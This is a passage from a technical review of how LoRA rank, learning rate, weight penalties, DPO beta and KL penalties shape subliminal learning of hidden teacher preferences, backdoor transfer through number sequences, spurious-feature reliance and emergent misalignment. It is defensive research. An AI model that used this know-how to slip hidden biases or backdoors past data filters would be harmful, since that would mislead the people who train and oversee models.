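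Whether the number sequences teach a preference for cats depends on the model trained on them. Anthropic reports that in the original experiments, preferences did not pass reliably between models with different starting points. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million of Qwen's sequences, and it named the cat in only a few percent of its answers, compared with 57 to 80% for Qwen students.

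They also studied two related settings. In *phantom transfer*, a teacher that favours the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan answers ordinary instructions, and filters remove any answer that refers to the favoured subject. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes such preferences passing between model families through normal-looking text. This text may still contain hints, since about one answer in 200 in the Catholicism data included a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When Feng and colleagues regenerated the data and filtered it with a different judge, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often.

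*Logit-linear selection* chooses pairs from an existing preference dataset and trains the student on them with DPO. It scores each pair by how much a system prompt s, here "You really love owls", would shift the teacher towards the chosen response:

w = [ log π(y_w|x, s) − log π(y_l|x, s) ] − [ log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) ]

If the chosen response leads by 0.9 without the system prompt and by 1.2 with it, the pair's score, w, is 0.3. Feng and colleagues also adjust the score for response length. They keep high-scoring pairs, train OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on them without the system prompt, and count how many of its short stories feature owls. Before this training, 0.5% of the model's stories feature owls.

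### LoRA rank and the learning rate

In the number setting, transfer fell steadily as LoRA rank rose from 1 to 256 for all four animals that Feng and colleagues tested. In phantom transfer, every LoRA rank passed on the preference more strongly than full fine-tuning did. In logit-linear selection, low ranks also transferred the bias more strongly than full fine-tuning wherever it transferred at all. The trend across LoRA ranks was weaker in these two settings, and roughly flat for some targets and datasets.

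Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had reported a different pattern in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They trained Qwen students on 10,000 examples at each rank and counted how many answers contained the animal. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, although the best rank varied between animals.

| Animal | Untrained | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
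| Cat | 9.5% | 15.4% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.6% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.2% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 10.3% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |

The effect also disappeared under full fine-tuning, so they concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA.

However, Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0002, for every rank. LoRA software usually multiplies the correction BA by α/r, where α is a constant the engineer chooses. They set α equal to r, so the multiplier was 1 and the correction was a plain sum of r terms. At each step, the optimiser changes every trainable number by roughly the learning rate, whatever the rank. Early in training, 256 terms that all push a layer's output in the same direction can therefore move it about 256 times as far as one term can. This explanation is simplified, but it shows why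 a learning rate that suits rank 64 may leave a rank-1 adapter barely trained.

Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U at the shared learning rate, then repeated the comparison with the best rate for each rank. After this tuning, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. High ranks still did badly on 10,000 examples, so tuning removed only the left half of the inverted U.

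The "best" learning rate here is the one that gives the strongest transfer, after excluding students whose answers had become incoherent. An engineer who didn't know about the hidden bias would be more likely to choose the rate with the lowest loss on held-out data. Under that rule, transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins, but it was low at every rank for owls and dogs. The owl and dog results therefore show how much bias a low-rank student can acquire rather than how much it would acquire in ordinary use. Phantom transfer was nearly the same under both rules.

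The tuning also makes it less clear that low-rank students are more constrained, because with larger learning rates their weights may move just as far in the few directions available.

### Weight penalties and beta

If low rank helps because it regularises, other forms of regularisation should help a high-rank student. Feng and colleagues tested this with L1 and L2 penalties, which shrink every number θ in the adapter after each update:

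L2: θ ← (1 − ηλ) θ

L1: θ ← sign(θ) · max( |θ| − ηλ, 0 )

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. With η at 0.0002 and an L2 strength of 100, each step shrinks every number by 2%, so 0.01 becomes 0.0098 and 0.0001 becomes 0.000098. With an L1 strength of 1, each step subtracts 0.0002, so 0.01 again becomes 0.0098 but 0.0001 becomes zero. The L1 penalty therefore removes small changes.

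In one run, a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 examples without a penalty never named the cat. With an L1 penalty it did so 80% of the time, and with an L2 penalty 78%. At rank 256, the rates were 71% with L1 and 79% with L2, both higher than the 62% for a rank-8 student without a penalty. The researchers tried several penalty strengths and report the best, which somewhat favours the penalised students, but this effect is far too small to explain a rise from 0 to about 80%.

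In phantom transfer, penalties had a smaller effect and worked only over a limited range of strengths. An L2 penalty raised the share of answers naming Catholicism from 26% to 52% in a rank-256 student, close to the 54% of an unpenalised rank-8 student. Under full fine-tuning, penalising the distance from the original weights raised the share only from 14% to 21% (L2) or 19% (L1). So a penalty does not always make up for a lack of low-rank structure.

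Feng and colleagues varied beta in students trained with DPO. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the preference for owls at every rank and under full fine-tuning, on both datasets. At a beta of 0.02 or less, students either became incoherent or barely acquired the preference. At 0.64, some or all of the gain disappeared.

As beta increased over the same range, the students' implicit rewards ranked more held-out pairs correctly. Accuracy and transfer rose together up to a beta of 0.16, which suggests that the weakly regularised students fit their data poorly in general. At 0.64, accuracy was higher still but transfer had fallen, so a student can learn the preference data better while acquiring less of the hidden bias.

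### New examples and repeated examples

Training on more unique data strengthened the hidden preference, as lowering the rank did. With 10,000 sequences, students of rank 32 and above barely acquired the preference for cats. With 500,000, students of every rank tested acquired it strongly, as did fully fine-tuned students. A fully fine-tuned student needed a million examples to acquire a preference for dogs. The effect therefore also occurs without LoRA, but full fine-tuning needs far more data to produce it.

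A larger dataset also means more training steps, so Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 10,000 sequences 40 times. The students memorised the sequences within a few passes, while their preference for cats continued to rise slowly. After about 6,000 updates, the high-rank students still preferred cats less than those trained twice on 25,800 different sequences, which took fewer than 800 updates. Training on new examples evidently strengthens the preference more than repeating old ones.

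*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also found little dependence on rank with a fairly large dataset. Its students, based on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, trained on 100,000 number sequences. The log-probability of the teacher's preferred answer rose by 3.87 at rank 8 and by 3.42 at rank 256, so the probability grew about 48-fold and 31-fold. The paper used a different model and a more sensitive measure than Nief and colleagues, so data may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

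Feng and colleagues suggest that new data helps because memorising it takes more bits. As an invented example, suppose that memorising a sequence takes 20 bits and describing the teacher's bias takes 400,000. Describing the bias then takes fewer bits than memorising once there are more than 20,000 sequences. Repeating old sequences doesn't change the comparison.

More data probably affects length bias differently from memorisation. Unlike a memorised dataset, a link between length and reward has a short description that doesn't grow with the data. On Marty and colleagues' account, more examples should therefore eventually favour a better rule.

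A competing explanation of why new data helps doesn't require the bias to be simple. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher its preference by adding a known vector to its internal activations. The student also learned a vector, so they could compare the two directly. The student recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences when it trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. It did much worse when trained only on the numbers the teacher sampled, even with tens of thousands of sequences.

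A small dataset therefore already contains enough information to identify the preference, but chance variation in the sampled numbers obscures it. In their analysis, the student first learns the parts of the vector that strongly affect the numbers, then the parts that affect them weakly. Once it has fully learned a given part, the error that remains is about

1 / √(λN)

where N is the number of training tokens and λ here measures how strongly that part affects the predictions. With 10,000 tokens, the error is 0.01 when λ is 1, but 1 when λ is 0.0001. Further passes over the same data fit these errors more closely, while new samples make them smaller. New continuations of old prompts worked as well as new prompts did.

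A penalty or a low rank might strengthen the hidden bias for the same reason, by stopping the student from fitting noise in the directions that affect the numbers least. This is an inference, because the student in these experiments learned a single vector, not a LoRA adapter. If this is right, regularisation strengthens the bias because the bias is a consistent signal in noisy data, whether or not it is simple.

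### Whether the bias is a simple change

Feng and colleagues propose that regularisation favours simple solutions and that the hidden preferences are simple changes to the student. To examine this, they split each weight update into its singular directions (independent components ordered by size), kept only the largest few in each weight matrix, and measured the preference again. The table shows the share of answers that name the target, from one run per student.

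| Student | Whole update | Largest direction | Largest eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl, rank 8, 250,000 examples | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Owl, rank 256, 250,000 examples | 96% | 28% | 96% |
| Owl, full fine-tuning, 1 million examples | 86% | 2% | 19% |
| Cat, rank 128, 10,000 examples, no penalty | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Cat, rank 128, 10,000 examples, L2 penalty | 78% | 72% | 78% |
| Catholicism, rank 8 | 54% | 8% | 54% |

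In the low-rank owl student, one direction per matrix was nearly enough to produce the effect. The L2 penalty also concentrated the update of a rank-128 student, raising the share of the update's squared size in the largest direction from 15% to 87%. Nief and colleagues similarly found that the largest direction accounted for most of the effect at ranks below 64.

Discarding directions also shrinks the update, which could weaken the preference by itself. When Feng and colleagues scaled the remaining directions back up to the size of the whole update, the eight largest restored the full 86% in the fully fine-tuned owl student. That student's update was still spread over a great many directions, so a model can acquire the bias without learning a low-rank update.

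A change is "simple" here if it needs only a few directions in the weights, which is different from a feature being easy for a program to compute from the text. A preference for cats could be a simple change because the model already has a concept of cats and a way to follow an instruction about them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) provides some support for this. Transfer became stronger when student training was changed to resemble learning a new system prompt, even in Llama-3 models that had shown little transfer before.

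Nief and colleagues also found that the preference depended on the system prompt. At rank 64, a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 46.3% of its answers with that prompt and in 12.8% with an empty one. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

### Traits that need more than one direction

If simplicity is the reason, the best degree of regularisation should depend on the trait's complexity, because a very low rank could prevent a student from learning a trait that needs several directions. Feng and colleagues tested this with a backdoor, a hidden rule that made the teacher answer in French if a question contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities over number sequences picked up the rule best at ranks 3 to 8. Transfer was weaker at ranks 1 and 2 and fell from rank 32 onwards. Fully fine-tuned students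 did not pick up the rule at all, although they matched the teacher's number predictions as well as the LoRA students did.

It is unclear whether the backdoor needs about three directions, because the teacher learned it through a rank-8 adapter and the best student rank might reflect the rank of that adapter. Cutting the teacher's update down to one direction also preserved nearly all of its French answers, although preserving the difference in probability between French and English answers took about three.

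In another test, the teacher had learned to count letters and was 93% accurate, compared with 10% for the untrained model. Students trained on its answers to ordinary instructions gained some of this skill. The gain was about the same at LoRA ranks from 1 to 128 and about half as large under full fine-tuning. This is consistent with LoRA transferring more than full fine-tuning does, but it gives no evidence that any one rank is best.

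A more controlled test used a small image network. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images, through ten of its outputs, while three extra outputs received no training of their own. A student with the same initial weights learned to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise, and became able to classify digits. Its accuracy rose with rank, peaked at ranks of 8 to 64, and then fell. With enough noise images, it instead levelled off at around rank 16.

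Feng and colleagues then restricted the rank of the teacher's update, and the student's accuracy stopped rising once the rank of its own update reached about the same value. This is their best evidence for the proposed link, because they varied the complexity of what the student had to learn while keeping the task the same. However, the experiment used a tiny network, and training for five times as many steps removed part of the decline in accuracy at the highest ranks, so some of those students had been undertrained.

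Complexity alone does not easily explain one result. When a vector added to the teacher's activations replaced the system prompt, preferences for owls, cats and dogs transferred about equally at every rank from 1 to 256, with only 10,000 examples. The preferences were the same as before, so the rank trend must also depend on how the teacher expresses them in the data. The analysis by Chen and colleagues would suggest that a stronger or cleaner signal might make regularisation unnecessary.

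### A KL penalty that suppressed the transfer

Some regularisation does prevent subliminal learning. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, which other researchers have proposed to counter broader misalignment. They trained rank-8 students on 7,500 number sequences. In Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 9.1 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points with the penalty.

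The two penalties work differently, so this result need not contradict the results for beta. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalised any difference between the student's and the original model's predictions on the training completions. In the number setting, these differences carry the preference, so the penalty acts directly on the signal. A rank limit or a weight penalty restricts only the kind of update the student can use and still lets it match the teacher's numbers. DPO with a larger beta still rewards the student for ranking the selected pairs correctly.

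The strength of the penalty might matter too, since a beta of 0.64 also reduced transfer. But Yanagisawa and colleagues varied a constant KL weight from 0.0001 to 10 in students learning mathematical reasoning, and found no intermediate strength that increased the animal preference. As they weakened the penalty, mathematical accuracy recovered first, and the preference then continued to grow.

They also tested a visible trait, which resembles response length more closely than a hidden preference does. A teacher solved maths problems in French, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on its solutions. Over the course of ordinary training, the student answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time on average. The KL penalty kept that share at its original 5.5% and preserved most of the gain in maths accuracy, which rose from 29.3% to 51.8% with the penalty and to 59.1% without it.

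### How far the results apply to length

Transfer increased between betas of 0.04 and 0.16, and in the length regression by Rafailov and colleagues, R² was highest under small KL budgets. In both cases, a tighter constraint went with stronger unintended learning. Any connection between the two results is an inference, because Feng and colleagues did not test the capacity hypothesis.

Length could hardly have been a cue in their beta experiment, because they cut every response to its first 20 tokens before training. They also measured behaviour rather than R², by counting stories about owls.

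The closest behavioural comparison for length is the experiment by Park and colleagues, where lowering beta made answers longer. In logit-linear selection, lowering beta instead led to fewer stories about owls, except when beta was very large. Beta values aren't comparable between the two experiments, so the experiments might cover different parts of a single hump-shaped curve. Alternatively, a loosely constrained model may drift easily towards longer text, while a preference for owls may emerge only when the model has to fit many weak signals at once.

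To test length directly, one would need to train DPO students with several ranks and betas on full-length preference pairs, tuning the learning rate for each. If the capacity hypothesis applies to low-rank updates, padding a response should raise its implicit reward more, relative to a real improvement in quality, in low-rank students than in high-rank ones, even if the low-rank students don't write longer answers.

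## Penalties that weaken reliance on a spurious feature

Regularisation usually strengthened the hidden preferences that Feng and colleagues studied, but in other experiments it weakened reliance on a spurious feature. The effect depends largely on whether the penalty applies to the size of the weights, the distance from the pretrained model or the model's outputs.

### How an L2 penalty divides weight between two features

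Suppose a linear model predicts a label y, which is +1 or −1, from two features that take the same values. The core feature x always equals the label. The spurious feature s equals it in 90% of examples, which gives a correlation ρ of 0.8. Training minimises

E[ (y − w₁x − w₂s)² ] + λ( w₁² + w₂² )

where w₁ and w₂ are the two weights and λ is the strength of the L2 penalty. The solution is

w₁ = (1 + λ − ρ²) / ( (1 + λ)² − ρ² )

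w₂ = λρ / ( (1 + λ)² − ρ² )

| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight ÷ core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.77 |

The model gives the spurious feature no weight until a penalty is added. It then uses both features, because the penalty grows with the square of each weight and two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large one. The spurious weight rises until λ reaches 0.6, then falls as the penalty shrinks both weights, but it keeps rising relative to the core weight. Whether a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature therefore depends on whether we measure the spurious weight itself or its size relative to the core weight, much as slope and R² can lead to different conclusions in the length regression.

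A feature's scale also affects how much the model relies on it, but only when there is a penalty. If the spurious feature takes the values +3 and −3, a third of the weight has the same effect on the prediction and incurs a ninth of the penalty. With λ at 1, the spurious feature then moves the prediction by 0.51 and the core feature by 0.30, so the model misclassifies every example where the two conflict. At the original scale, it classified all of these examples correctly.

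*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) uses the term *availability* for whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than its predictive power alone would suggest. In the linear example, availability comes from the feature's scale. The paper found that nonlinear models were more prone to shortcuts than linear ones, and that depth made the bias worse, so the linear example may understate the problem in a language model.

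Choosing the penalty strength that gives the lowest loss on ordinary test data doesn't solve the problem of reliance on a spurious feature. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove that, for linear regression with an L2 penalty, this strength lies in a range where a stronger penalty makes the model learn more of the spurious correlation. Weakening the penalty would make the model learn less of it, but would also raise the test loss.

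### Weight decay and rare patterns

An L2 penalty is more useful against rare features than against common ones. If a feature is uncorrelated with the others, the penalty multiplies its weight by v/(v + λ), where v is the feature's average squared value. With λ at 0.01, a feature that is +1 or −1 in every example keeps 99% of its weight, while one that is 1 in one example in a thousand and 0 in the rest keeps 9%.

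Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested such patterns in image classifiers. They added a small shape or a patch of noise to a few training images from one class. They added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 10 percentage points. This measures causal reliance on the pattern, as a padding test does for length. With the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered images in a training set of at least 50,000 were enough to raise the count significantly.

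Weight decay, the usual form of L2 penalty in neural networks, lowered the count but never removed the link completely. At a suitable strength, it also improved accuracy on images with the pattern, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, did not help unless it also reduced accuracy.

These were small classifiers by current standards. The result also does not carry over easily to length, because the effect of weight decay depends on the feature being rare, and every response has a length.

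More recent work suggests that weight decay can matter a great deal even when it isn't the method under study. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, examined methods that use masks to mark the irrelevant parts of an image. The basic version minimises

prediction loss + λ‖ m ⊙ ∇ₓf ‖² + μ‖θ‖²

Here m is the mask, ∇ₓf measures how much the output changes with each pixel, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. The middle term therefore penalises sensitivity to irrelevant pixels, and the last term is weight decay on the parameters θ.

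When the researchers removed more and more of the masks but left weight decay unchanged, worst-group accuracy hardly changed for any method that used weight decay. They hypothesise that weight decay may control robustness more than the masks do, or at least that the masks can't work without it. When they reduced weight decay in proportion to the masks, the older methods deteriorated quickly.

Weight decay also shrinks the weights that serve useful features. On photographs of skin lesions, where many benign cases show a coloured patch, the basic method raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy across the groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. The model had become insensitive to the lesions as well as the patches. Ghitu and colleagues designed a version that penalises sensitivity to irrelevant pixels across small random changes to those pixels. It reached 78.2% in the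 worst group and 87.3% on average.

### Strong regularisation with a worst-group loss

The same L2 penalty can help or harm depending on the loss it accompanies. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, compared the ordinary average loss with one that minimises

max over groups g of the average loss in group g

They used the Waterbirds and CelebA images, with groups such as water birds on land. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group.

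| Dataset and L2 penalty | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong | 37.8% | 86.7% |

With the standard penalty, the networks fitted almost every training image, including the exceptions. The loss was then close to zero in every group, so there was little for the worst-group loss to correct. The strong penalty, 10,000 times the standard one on Waterbirds, made a perfect fit impossible. Networks trained with the average loss then lost accuracy mainly on the rare groups, the smallest of which had 56 of the 4,795 images. Their accuracy on the worst group's training images fell to 35.7%, compared with 97.5% under the worst-group loss. Average test accuracy stayed above 95% in both cases, so it did not reveal this difference.

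This fits the later finding that regularisation helped overparameterised image classifiers, because that experiment also gave the rare groups extra weight. The result may not extend to language. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on natural language inference, a stronger L2 penalty left worst-group accuracy the same or made it worse. Stopping training early helped, but again mainly with the worst-group loss, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for the average loss.

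Standard DPO minimises an average loss, so a strong weight penalty might result in a poor fit to pairs in which the shorter response won. But those pairs make up nearly half of typical preference data, so fitting them poorly would raise the average loss far more than fitting 56 images poorly.

### Keeping a language model close to its pretrained state

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, limited how far fine-tuning could move a model from its starting point. They trained the language model RoBERTa to label Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using data filtered so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. In the training data for a second task, every online comment containing "people" was toxic.

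Ordinary fine-tuning changed how the model represented these words. Before fine-tuning, the words whose internal vectors were closest to that of "movie" included "film" and "music", but afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed".

To prevent this, the researchers tried four constraints. One froze the language model and trained only the final classifier. A second did the same but also trained a set of prompt vectors. The other two trained the whole model, but one penalised changes in each token's output vector and the other penalised the squared change in the weights. The table gives accuracy on test data filtered like the training data and on unfiltered examples that contain one of the chosen words.

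| Training method | Reviews, filtered | Reviews, unfiltered | Comments, filtered | Comments, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Frozen model | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Frozen model with trained prompt | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Penalty on output vectors | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Penalty on weight changes | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
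| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did little better than chance on the unfiltered examples. With the best constraints, the fine-tuned model did nearly as well as one trained on unfiltered data, with only a small loss on the filtered test. Freezing the model completely gave the smallest improvement in both tasks, so more constraint wasn't always better. A frozen model still represents the word "movie", so the final classifier can presumably learn to use it.

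The filtered data contained no reviews that contradicted the link, so the improvement must have come from what RoBERTa had learned in pretraining. The model probably already represented "disappointing" as negative, whereas treating "movie" as negative required a larger change. Chew and colleagues state as a limitation that their methods assume the pretrained model doesn't already contain the spurious link. They also found that the gap between the two tests was smaller for models with better initial representations.

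Their penalty on weight changes has the same form as one that Feng and colleagues used on fully fine-tuned student models, where it slightly strengthened the hidden preference. The form of a penalty therefore doesn't determine by itself whether the penalty helps.

### KL penalties and emergent misalignment

KL penalties have also limited *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is an overly broad generalisation rather than reliance on a spurious feature, but the question is again whether a penalty blocks the unintended learning before it blocks the intended learning.

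*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment, needs a smaller change to the weights and is a more stable solution. We might therefore expect a penalty on weight size to favour general misalignment. A KL penalty suppressed it, but a little training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread.

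Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They added a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the training examples. The table shows how often a model judge rated the answers misaligned. The narrow questions came from the same field as the training data.

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Narrow questions, no penalty | Narrow questions, KL penalty |
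|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty reduced misalignment on general questions by more than 90% in every case. It also reduced the narrow behaviour, which was the trained task, by between 31% and 62%. Each result comes from a single run, but the pattern was similar in a 32-billion-parameter model.

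The KL penalty reduced performance much more when the task contradicted the model's earlier training. In one test, the researchers swapped the meanings of arithmetic operators. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30 to 38% of the altered problems. With the penalty, it solved 0 to 1%, no more than before training. The penalty did not seem to hinder learning when the material was merely unfamiliar. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, accuracy rose from zero to 41.6% without the penalty and to 44.6% with it.

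The strength of the penalty also affected the results. In reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a KL penalty. With the penalty, it reached 87.7% at a beta of 0.1 and 78.3% at 0.3, but only 61.3% at 1, which was below its score before training.

A penalty on changes to the model's internal vectors had almost no effect on emergent misalignment. Changing the training data often worked better than any penalty. The researchers added 5% ordinary question-and-answer examples, choosing those that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did. In the 7B model, this reduced general misalignment by an average of 94% without weakening the narrow behaviour. But in the 32B model, the KL penalty reduced general misalignment more than the added examples did on three of the four datasets.

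A comparison between a penalty and added data should match the lengths of the responses, because differences in length may otherwise complicate it. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of this. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

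### An information-bottleneck argument for KL penalties

There is also a theoretical argument that a KL penalty should make a model ignore spurious features. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, base it on the information bottleneck, an objective that rewards a model for keeping information about the right output Y and charges it for keeping information about the input X:

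I(Y; π) − β I(X; π)

I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. It is hard to compute for a language model, so the second term is replaced with the KL divergence from the reference model, which is treated as an upper bound on that term. A smaller divergence would then mean that the model retains less information about the prompt, including irrelevant details such as its phrasing.

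The paper argues for this but does not measure it, and its experiments concern a different problem, the loss of general knowledge during fine-tuning. The argument also has a gap, because the upper bound holds when the reference distribution is the same for every prompt, but a reference language model's distribution depends on the prompt. Suppose the reference model always answers "yes" to one of two equally common prompts and "no" to the other. An unchanged copy has a KL divergence of zero from it, but the copy's answer still carries one bit of information about which prompt it received.

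A KL penalty therefore discourages only new dependence on the prompt. It may stop a model from learning a new spurious link, but it also discourages the model from unlearning any link the reference model already has. Chew and colleagues' methods have the same limitation.

### When a penalty should help

The linear example shows why counterexamples matter so much. The spurious feature still has three times the scale of the core one, and the penalty is weak (λ = 0.01). If the two features always agree in the training data, the spurious one accounts for about 90% of the prediction. If they disagree in 10% of examples, its share falls to about 2%. Without counterexamples, the prediction loss is the same whichever feature the model uses, so even a tiny penalty determines how much it relies on each.

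In that case, the outcome depends on which feature the pretrained model can use more easily. If the core feature has three times the scale instead, it accounts for 90% of the prediction. This could explain why constraints helped so much in the review experiment, where the model could already use opinion words easily but not the link to "movie". If the pretrained model can already use the spurious feature easily, the same constraint should make it rely on that feature more.

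Counterexamples help only if the penalty is weak enough for the model to learn from them. With λ at 1, the model relies mainly on the larger spurious feature, even though that feature is wrong in 10% of examples. The Waterbirds networks failed in much the same way when trained to minimise average loss with a strong penalty.

Preference data contains many counterexamples to the rule that longer responses are better, so a mild penalty shouldn't prevent a model from learning that length is a poor guide to quality. A strong penalty might prevent this if length is easier for the model to use than quality. Which is easier probably varies between models, and researchers would have to measure it before preference training.

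A penalty can also block the intended feature before the spurious one, as it did with the swapped operators. A high beta reduced both the quality and the length of responses from Park and colleagues' models. However, Yanagisawa and colleagues found a range of strengths at which a KL penalty blocked the animal preference more than the skill in mathematics.

Training with DPO at several betas, as in the experiment proposed for low-rank updates, could show whether such a range exists. If, as beta rises, padding stops raising the implicit reward before answers compared at equal length stop improving, a beta between those two points keeps the improvement without the reliance on length. If the improvement disappears first, a larger beta will only make length a bigger part of what the model learns.
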